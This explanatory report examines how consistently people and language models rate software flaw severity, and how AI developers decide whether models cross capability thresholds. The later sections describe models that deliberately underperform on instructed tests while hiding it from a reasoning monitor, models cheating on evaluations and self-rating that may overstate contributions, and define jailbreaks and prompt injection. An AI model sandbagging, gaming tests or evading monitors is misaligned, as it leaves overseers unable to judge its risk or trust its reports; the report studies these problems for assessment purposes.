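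Other features of the pilot made agreement look better than it would in practice. Five of the six analysts had written SSVC, and the sixth found two places where the authors shared an understanding they had not written down. The analysts also met to discuss their differences and could change their answers before anyone calculated kappa. On the other hand, they had no guidance on how to choose between answers. CERT/CC warns that its kappas are comparable only between questions with the same number of options.

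CERT/CC made about ten changes after the pilot. It dropped the portfolio question, added advice on gathering information about mission and safety, and specified that exposing login details counts as total impact if they give access to the whole system. It did not repeat the test. The pilot also didn't include CISA's "automatable" question, and CISA's mission question has three answers instead of five, so the figures apply only loosely to the tree in use today.

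One of the nine vulnerabilities was in a State Bank of Waterloo mobile app that, like MyPallete, failed to check server certificates. The most common answer on technical impact was "total". The NVD had scored this flaw 5.9, or Medium, although it scored MyPallete 7.4 with a nearly identical description. The 5.9 would be consistent with an analyst counting the information an attacker could steal but not what the attacker could alter. The NVD's own analysts may therefore have disagreed with each other about this kind of flaw as much as they disagreed with IPA.

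The decision tree in CISA's 2026 patching directive has no question about the agency's mission. This prevents disagreements about mission, but an agency's benefits system and its canteen menu get the same patching deadline if the other answers match.

### Described cases and practice

If a scheme has to rely on a judgment, its designers can describe what each level means and let raters practise on cases with known answers. CISA's guide describes the levels for well-being. Financial harm is "material" if it would probably bankrupt several people, and "irreversible" if it could destabilise something like an election or the financial system. With these descriptions, raters assessing MyPallete would argue about how much an attacker could steal and from how many customers, instead of arguing vaguely about seriousness. The narrower question is still hard, but evidence could settle it.

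*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports high agreement after this kind of preparation, though the study was small. The paper analyses the security of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One rater scored the threats first. Eight people from universities and industry then rated threats with the same written rubric, after practising on two examples that didn't count towards the results. They answered the 11 base questions of CVSS version 4.0 and ten more from a scheme called AIVSS. A formula turned their answers into severity bands, which matched the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5 percent. Pairs of participants who rated the same threat agreed on the band about as often.

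The 92.5 percent agreement on bands looks far better than the results for CVSS users who scored flaws from short descriptions, and it goes against CERT/CC's prediction about schemes that add questions to CVSS. But the study had no comparison group without the rubric and examples, so we can't tell whether they caused the agreement. The figure also isn't corrected for chance, and raters would often have matched by chance if most of the threats belonged in the same band. Raters can also agree on a band while differing on many of the 21 answers behind it.

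The participants never calculated a score or chose a band, so they couldn't easily work backwards from a result they wanted. That part of the design is worth copying, whatever the cause.

There is less evidence that training helps, because few people in Wunder and colleagues' survey had taken a course. CISA offers on-demand training in SSVC, but whether it improves agreement between raters is unknown.

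### Separate ratings before discussion

A team can also ask several people to rate a flaw and combine their answers. If they talk first, the others may simply follow the most senior or most confident person, and the team ends up with one opinion held by five people. *Structured expert elicitation* is a family of procedures designed to prevent this. One of them, the IDEA protocol, has four steps, which give it its name:

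1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question alone and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The experts compare evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to reach a consensus.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
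4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Suppose four analysts separately estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within a month, and their answers are 5, 10, 15 and 50 percent. They then discuss the flaw. The fourth analyst explains that criminals are already selling an exploit, which the others didn't know, and someone else points out that it works only on an old version. They estimate again and give 20, 25, 30 and 45 percent, which average 30. If they had talked before estimating, and the first analyst had opened with "5 percent at most", the fourth might have kept quiet.

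In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a test of the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored their estimates after the events. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence that the protocol can make estimates more accurate, but the test's questions could be settled by later measurement, unlike the question of whether the loss of confidentiality in MyPallete was "low" or "high".

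Roger Cooke's method, an older alternative, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. A security team could use past vulnerabilities as test questions, as long as the experts didn't remember what had happened to each one.

Combining ratings helps only if the raters make different mistakes. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, only about 40 percent of people gave FIRST's answer for the scope of the cross-site scripting flaws. A majority vote among three such people would match FIRST's answer about 35 percent of the time, and a vote among 15 only about 21 percent. As the team grew, its votes would become more consistent but more often wrong by FIRST's standard. Discussion could fix this if someone on the team had read the documentation.

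In the SSVC pilot, participants similarly rated separately, then met, and could then change their ratings. Agreement on mission and safety still stayed low, so discussion doesn't always resolve a vague question.

### Probabilities instead of labels

In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen argue that companies should stop using labels such as High and Medium. Instead, an expert should estimate the probability that an event will happen within a set period, and give a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the loss it would cause. A computer can then simulate thousands of possible years and show how likely the company is to lose more than a given amount. They also recommend *calibration training*, in which people answer quiz questions and learn to make their 90 percent ranges wide enough to contain the correct answer nine times out of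 ten.

Two raters can both choose a label such as High while having different probabilities in mind, so raters may appear to agree less when a team first switches from labels to probabilities. But unlike labels, probabilities let the team check its experts' estimates against what actually happens, as the developers of EPSS did with their model.

The check is weak when events are rare. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 independent events a 1 percent chance when the true chance is 2 percent. There is about a 40 percent chance that at most one of them will happen, in which case the analyst would look well calibrated despite being wrong by a factor of two. A single company may never record enough serious attacks to detect such an error.

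CERT/CC opposes numbers for a different reason. It doubts that measuring one vulnerability reveals much about others, because each relates differently to the systems and people around it. It also prefers decisions to be distinct, and complains that a CVSS score of 8.9 is 60 percent High and 40 percent Critical. In calculating those percentages, CERT/CC mistakes FIRST's allowance of 0.5 points for a margin of error on each score. Categories don't remove the uncertainty either. An SSVC analyst who is 60 percent sure that an impact is partial has to write "partial", and a manager reading the result can't tell that the analyst nearly chose "total".

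CERT/CC is right that numbers alone don't make up for missing evidence. But EPSS forecasts came fairly close to the observed rate of attempted attacks, so at least that rate can be predicted across many vulnerabilities. Data on the loss to one company are scarce, so the main reason to use probabilities there is that they show how uncertain an expert is.

### Language models as raters

Language models can score thousands of flaws in a day, which is attractive now that the NVD no longer routinely scores every flaw. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and asked them the eight questions of CVSS version 3.1. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the public CVE List. GPT-5 did best overall. The last column shows how often the most common answer would be correct.

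| Question | GPT-5 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

GPT-5 did much better on losses than the simple rule, which ignores the description, but barely better on attack complexity. It averaged 79 percent across the eight questions, but a CVSS score depends on all eight answers. If its mistakes on different questions were unrelated, it would get all eight right for only about 15 percent of flaws. The real figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster on the same flaws. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

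Jafarikhah and colleagues left the CVE numbers out of the prompts because, in a smaller test, the models had used them to recall published scores. Including the numbers would have made the evaluation mostly a test of memory.

Training a model on the NVD's past ratings makes its own ratings much more consistent with the NVD's. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. It matched the NVD's whole vector for 48.8 percent of them and the severity label for 69.9 percent. A much simpler program that looks only at which words appear in a description reached 44.1 and 67.1 percent, so learning which words go with which ratings accounts for much of the model's accuracy.

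The trained model matched the NVD more than 90 percent of the time even on scope, which people in Wunder and colleagues' survey had disagreed about. A model can learn a convention like the NVD's from thousands of examples without anyone explaining it.

However, models shouldn't do the arithmetic. Before training, Phi-3.5-mini's score matched its own eight answers for only 3.4 percent of 2,000 sampled flaws. It got the severity label right for 20.8 percent when it chose the score itself, and 43.5 percent when the researchers calculated the score from its answers with the CVSS formula.

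An AI model may rate the same flaw differently from one run to the next. Jafarikhah and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but they measured accuracy, not repeatability. In a related test, *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same AI system ten times on the same copy of Pillow, an image-processing library, to look for flaws. The runs produced 243 different findings, of which only 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 appeared in just one. Ratings should vary less, because finding flaws involves many more steps than rating one, but a team that relies on a model should run it more than once to check.

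### Did experts agree with Claude's ratings?

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software and rated their severity. The flaws were newly discovered, so the model couldn't have looked them up. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with its severity level in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent.

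This is higher agreement than most studies of human raters have found, but the results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. If Claude and the contractors had each rated 90 percent of the reports High and the rest Critical, they would have agreed 82 percent of the time by chance, and 89 percent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.39. The real ratings may have been more varied. If the contractors saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, they may also have deferred to it in some cases.

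A larger sample six weeks later gave less favorable results. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated High or Critical. The reviewers found that 1,587 were real vulnerabilities and confirmed 1,094 of those as High or Critical. They lowered about 31 percent of the real vulnerabilities to Medium or below.

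The smallest sample gives the worst result. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a count by Echo, a software security company, of 27 findings that had received CVE numbers by late May 2026. It compared Claude's ratings with those from independent scorers and the software's maintainers:

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
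| **Claude** | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| **Independent scorers and maintainers** | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The two sets of ratings matched for 13 of the 27 findings. Claude rated 13 of the other 14 too high and one too low. These totals give a kappa of about 0.16. Only one of Claude's eight Critical ratings stayed Critical.

In one of the downgraded cases, Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs business processes, as Critical because an attacker could control work belonging to other users. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or Low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only processes whose names they knew. In another case, Claude rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO as Critical, an outside firm rated it High, and the maintainers settled on Medium. Help Net Security concludes that it is hard to tell from source code how people deploy software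 and what access an attacker needs. Human raters working from short descriptions have much the same problem.

Echo's 27 cases are few and unlikely to be typical, since most findings had no CVE number yet. Maintainers may also prefer low ratings for their own software, as some critics suspected of curl's maintainers. But almost all the errors were in the same direction, and the larger sample also contained many downgrades, so Claude probably did overrate severity. More recent data from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) should help to check this. As of 2 November, it had recorded 6,376 findings reviewed by outside firms. Once a finding has been reported, the dashboard lists the ratings from Claude, the firm and the maintainer separately.

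### Copying the mistakes in the training labels

A model that always gave the same answers could still repeat the mistakes in its training data. Dixit and colleagues used the NVD's answers for both training and testing, and they acknowledge that these answers are fallible human judgments that analysts dispute and later revise.

Training a model on analysts' ratings can exaggerate the analysts' habits. Suppose that many descriptions don't specify what an attacker could read, that the loss is high in half of these cases, and that cautious NVD analysts rated it "high" in 80 percent of them. A model that gives the most likely answer would then rate the loss "high" every time. Tested against the NVD's answers, it would appear 80 percent accurate, but its true accuracy would be 50 percent. Something like this may explain why Dixit and colleagues' model gave 20.0 percent of flaws a score of 9.8,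 while the NVD gave that score to 10.5 percent. Fewer than half of the flaws that the model labelled Critical had that rating in the NVD.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that different types of organisation tend to score vulnerabilities differently. A model trained on software vendors' scores might therefore rate a flaw differently from one trained on the NVD's, and each would look accurate when tested on scores from its own source.

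Combining ratings from several models doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' study, all six models were wrong about availability for the same 28.7 percent of flaws, and combining their answers raised average accuracy by only one percentage point. The researchers mostly blame descriptions that omit essential facts. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tested models on bug bounty reports, also found that the models erred in consistent directions, so averaging would not cancel the errors.

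Sometimes, though, models are marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited several tests of language models' security knowledge. In one question about a flaw from 2025, the official answer was that the attack is local and needs a user's help, which gives a score of 7.8. Most models answered that the attack is remote and needs no help, which gives 9.8. The audit found that the NVD and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports, both supported the models' answer. A model trained to match the official answer would have learned the mistake and scored higher on the test.

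## How do AI developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and do assessors agree?

AI developers judge their models against written capability thresholds, much as Microsoft's engineers judged flaws against the bug bar. A wrong rating of a software flaw mostly affects that software's users, but a mistake about whether a model has crossed a threshold can put a dangerous model into general use or hold back a harmless one.

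### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

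Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The CB-1 row below follows *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, and the CB-2 row follows the paraphrase in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Italics mark words that careful assessors could read differently.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
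| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give *meaningful* help to novices with a *basic* technical background, so that they can make known weapons |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a *highly dangerous* new threat, or make a regulated or new one itself if connected to the right equipment |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove *bottlenecks* to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against *reasonably hardened* targets |
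| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in *many hardened*, *critical* systems by itself, or plan and carry out *novel* attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help as much as a *highly performant* mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Work as a *superhuman* research scientist, or produce a *generational* improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for *several* months |
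| Anthropic, CB-1 | *Significantly* help people with a *basic* technical background to obtain and use weapons with *serious potential* for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | *Functionally substitute* for *world-leading* specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |

Only the Critical level for self-improvement contains a number that an assessor could measure, and someone still has to decide what counts as a generational improvement. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example, which works like a described case in the bug bar.

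Similar thresholds can differ in important ways. OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern known weapons and people with basic technical training. But CB-1 covers both getting and using a weapon, while OpenAI's level covers only making one. OpenAI also compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. A model that could help a novice make a weapon but not use it might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's.

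OpenAI has also described its High cyber level in two ways. In the framework, OpenAI's examples are models that automate attacks. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI describes High as the ability to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that assisted human attackers without automating anything could be High under the second description but not under the first. The exploits in the second description also sound closer to the framework's Critical level.

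### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI's framework sets out how the company reaches a verdict before it releases a model:

1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen a cut-off in advance, which it calls an indicative threshold. A score beyond the cut-off suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
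3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
4. The group recommends safeguards and whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A CVSS score follows automatically from a rater's answers. The Safety Advisory Group has more freedom, because its verdict also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

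One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the High level in biology, all with questions about laboratory work. For three of them, OpenAI set the cut-off at roughly the score that would beat 80 percent of the experts who took the test. For the other, it used the score someone would get by always giving the experts' most common answer.

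| Test | Experts | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score can result from refusals rather than inability. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers, which puts Astra above the cut-off on three tests. If refusals counted as wrong, Astra would exceed the cut-off on only two.

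The test of hands-on knowledge has 60 questions. The two percentages in the table correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so Astra refused or avoided 16 questions. It would have needed at least 11 of those right to beat the cut-off of 48. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86 percent, so it would probably have beaten the cut-off if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. OpenAI's way of counting looks reasonable here, but whether Astra beats the cut-off depends on it.

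The result also depends on which experts Astra is compared with. With only 12 people, the score that beats 80 percent of them depends mostly on how the third and fourth best did. If OpenAI had compared Astra with the typical expert instead of a very good one, Astra might have been above the cut-off on all four tests.

OpenAI concluded it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High. It gave no rule for reaching that conclusion from three tests out of four, and it thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. It said laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might still change its conclusion.

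The Critical threshold in biology concerns things that experts can't yet do reliably, so nobody can base the cut-off on expert performance. OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts experimental results. The table gives Astra's best result on each test, including results from versions trained not to refuse.

| What the model predicts | Cut-off | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus's shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
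| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells with various mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra reached none of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI decided that it was not Critical in biology. For each of the last three tests, OpenAI writes that setting a cut-off is "difficult" and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't report how much their answers varied. Astra would have reached the second test's cut-off if it had been set at 0.40 or lower, and readers would probably want to know if, for example, three of the 14 experts favored a cut-off that low.

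OpenAI retired one of these tests after noticing that some earlier versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true", to infer how many correct answers each question had. Assessors who trusted the test could have agreed on a score that was partly due to this leak.

The people who make these decisions all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. There has also been a dispute about who runs the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

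In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at three stages: research, use by employees and public release. At each stage, the company judges whether its protections are enough for what the model can do, and its judgments "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That sounds looser than the 2025 framework, in which the group reviews every report on a new model's capabilities, though OpenAI may not have intended a change.

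### How Astra became Critical

Astra's cyber rating went through three stages in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before based on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met it.

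OpenAI credits the change to more evidence and more tests. The August announcement gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence was new. The September post and the system card describe three main kinds:

- *Benchmarks.* Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of these flaws from its training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
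- *Long attacks supervised by OpenAI's experts.* Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary account, within 12 hours.
- *Tests by Irregular, an outside security company.* Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

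This is strong evidence that Astra is a much better attacker than its predecessor. Whether it is Critical depends on how one interprets the threshold. The supervised attacks that OpenAI describes hit two targets, a browser and an operating system, but the threshold requires "many". Irregular's results cover more kinds of target, but leave it unclear what counts as "hardened". OpenAI calls both of its targets hardened, while Irregular may use "fully hardened" to mean something stricter.

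The phrase "without human intervention" is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's experts could not give Astra ideas or steer its research, but they noticed that the first browser lacked protections, and they set a new task. A strict assessor might count that as intervention. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than the official wording and describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step".

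OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets, and both found that Astra could attack real software using previously unknown flaws, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI's summary of the work includes no opinion from Irregular on whether Astra is Critical. An assessor could accept all the results and still conclude that Astra falls short of the threshold, because two targets are too few or because Astra failed to compromise the best-protected ones.

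Erring towards a loose reading of the threshold is probably safer here. If missing a danger does far more harm than preparing for one that isn't there, a company should act well before it is certain. OpenAI did so in early August, while it still said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements. It had taken most of its precautions before the September verdict.

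A "cannot rule out" rating also makes agreement easier. Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is Critical and another thinks 60 percent. They would disagree about whether it is Critical but agree that they can't rule it out. However, the rating is less informative because it doesn't distinguish a 20 percent chance from a 60 percent chance. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has defined how small the chance has to be before they can rule it out.

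OpenAI was also changing its framework while applying it. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra. The September verdict used the 2025 wording of the threshold.

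That framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. Its compliance depends on whether those controls count as the safeguards it had to specify, which is again a question of how to read the framework's wording.

### When a developer rewrites the threshold

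Anthropic has reworded its thresholds several times, and each change shows where assessors could have disagreed. One threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

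Doubling researchers' productivity is quite different from doubling the rate of progress. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend five working and five waiting for experiments to finish on the company's computers. An AI system that doubles the researchers' productivity shortens the project to seven and a half weeks, so progress is only a third faster. Two assessors could agree about this effect and still disagree about whether the system crosses the threshold, because each could reasonably read the threshold's wording differently.

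The CB-2 threshold changed in May 2026. In ConductAtlas's summary, the earlier version described a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Now the model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification, but Anthropic says in its list of changes that it revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern".

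The new version seems harder to reach. A model that saved a team of competent biologists months of work might well meet the old description, but it would not replace a world-leading specialist. The change may be an improvement if the old wording covered help that wasn't very dangerous, but a verdict of "not reached" under the new wording can't be compared directly with one under the old.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 finds that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the card for the earlier Opus 5. These labels form an ordinal scale, so "low" is worse than "very low", but a reader can't tell from the labels alone whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold, or whether the assessors just became less sure.

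Developers also express verdicts with varying confidence. *CB Threat Models* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, "likely crossed" the CB-1 threshold. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology "precautionarily" and believes it is Critical in cyber. Nobody has attached numbers to these words, though an outsider might guess that "likely" means at least 50 percent and that "precautionarily" could mean much less.

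In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To make less depend on this judgment, Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, although its policy required a report on misalignment risks only for models that had crossed the threshold. It published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6.

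This is a good way to handle a judgment that nobody can make reliably. It replaces the question of whether a model has crossed a vaguely described threshold with the easier question of whether it is clearly better than an existing model. An unnecessary report wastes some effort, but missing a dangerous model would be much worse.

### Do different assessors reach the same result?

To measure agreement, several people would have to judge the same model separately, using the same evidence. CERT/CC ran a similar test of SSVC, in which six analysts rated nine vulnerabilities, and published the kappas (agreement scores) even though some were poor. OpenAI's account of its verdicts on Astra contains nothing similar. It doesn't report whether members of the Safety Advisory Group disagreed or how much the 14 biology experts differed.

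Outside testers do provide some evidence about results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8 percent on its virology test. OpenAI got 55.8 percent on what appears to be the same test, or 63.1 percent with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, and if OpenAI had done the same, its figure would have been about 60 percent. The two organisations' results are close, and every version of the score is far above the cut-off of 31 percent, so the difference in method doesn't matter.

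The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra can control its written reasoning, which developers read to check what a model is doing. Astra followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning has become easier for the model to control and so less reliable as evidence of what it is doing. But the institute had limited time and declined to judge overall how well developers can monitor Astra, so it gave no verdict that could agree or disagree with OpenAI's.

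Assessors can also agree on what a model did and still report very different scores. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

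The rules for cyber tests differ in a similar way. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then took control of the program using a different flaw that it recalled. ExploitBench gives full marks for this, but ExploitGym, which OpenAI also used, gives none unless the model exploits the intended flaw.

The shortcut counts as a failure if the test is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but as a success if it is meant to measure whether the model can break into the program, which is closer to what the Critical threshold is about. If a company chooses the scoring rule before seeing the results, it at least can't choose the rule to get the verdict it wants.

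Disagreements over results and disagreements over wording need different remedies:

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Different tests | Irregular's targets and OpenAI's | Testing the same targets |
| Different scoring rules | METR's three estimates | Agreeing on a rule in advance |
| Different cut-offs | The 14 experts' opinions, if they varied | Publishing each expert's answer |
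| Different readings of the threshold | "Many" and "hardened" | Describing cases that count and cases that don't |

More testing would resolve little if the assessors disagree about what "many" means. But if Irregular had broken into several fully hardened targets, assessors who read the threshold differently might well have agreed that Astra was Critical. Wording matters most for models close to the threshold, just as raters' errors matter most for flaws close to a cut-off.

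### Models that influence their own ratings

An AI model, unlike a software flaw, could get a lower risk rating by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on purpose, but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's.

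Astra did this because OpenAI asked it to, and the experiment isn't evidence that it held back on the real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch secret sandbagging if the model tried it. Two teams that ran the same test on such a model would get the same low score, so they would agree while both underestimating the danger.

OpenAI's framework gives assessors two ways to respond to sandbagging. They can find a way of testing that overcomes it, or they can use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The second is similar to counting refusals as correct answers, but it works less well because deliberate mistakes look like honest ones and are therefore harder to spot than refusals.

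Models have also begun to act as assessors. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude leads. This makes it easy to rate a large amount of work in the same way, but several copies of one model are not independent raters. If Claude tends to overstate its contribution, every copy may do so, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the ratings are right. Comparing a sample of the ratings with the judgments of the researchers who did the work would be a better check.

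### Could developers use one shared number?

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient whenever a model was about to pass a limit. The main measure would be *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

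A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Two assessors who ran the same calculation would get the same answer, because neither has to interpret words like "meaningful".

Comparing perplexity between companies is harder, partly because their models divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose one model splits "blackbird" into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity for the word is 4. Another model treats the word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity is 16. Both models predicted the word equally well, because each gave the whole word a probability of 1/16. Measuring uncertainty per letter would fix this problem, but the companies would also have to use the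 same text and keep it out of their training data.

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is a serious problem for validity, because a company could make a model much better at finding software flaws without changing its perplexity. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time, but it calculated the values from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

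Perplexity might still help developers decide when to run more demanding tests, since it is easy to measure and does not depend on how anyone interprets a threshold. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because under its proposal for the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that they can monitor what the model is doing.

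### Severity scores for attacks on AI systems

Security teams also need to rate attacks *on* AI models. One kind is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Another is *prompt injection*, in which an AI agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, such as a web page.

CVSS works better for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. If a prompt injection makes an agent send a user's files to a stranger, the user loses confidentiality, and a rater can score that loss in the usual way. But if a jailbreak gets a model to write malicious software, the attacker hasn't read anyone's data, altered anything or stopped the model from working. A rater who follows the rules strictly would enter "none" for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the score would be 0, however much harm the software could do.

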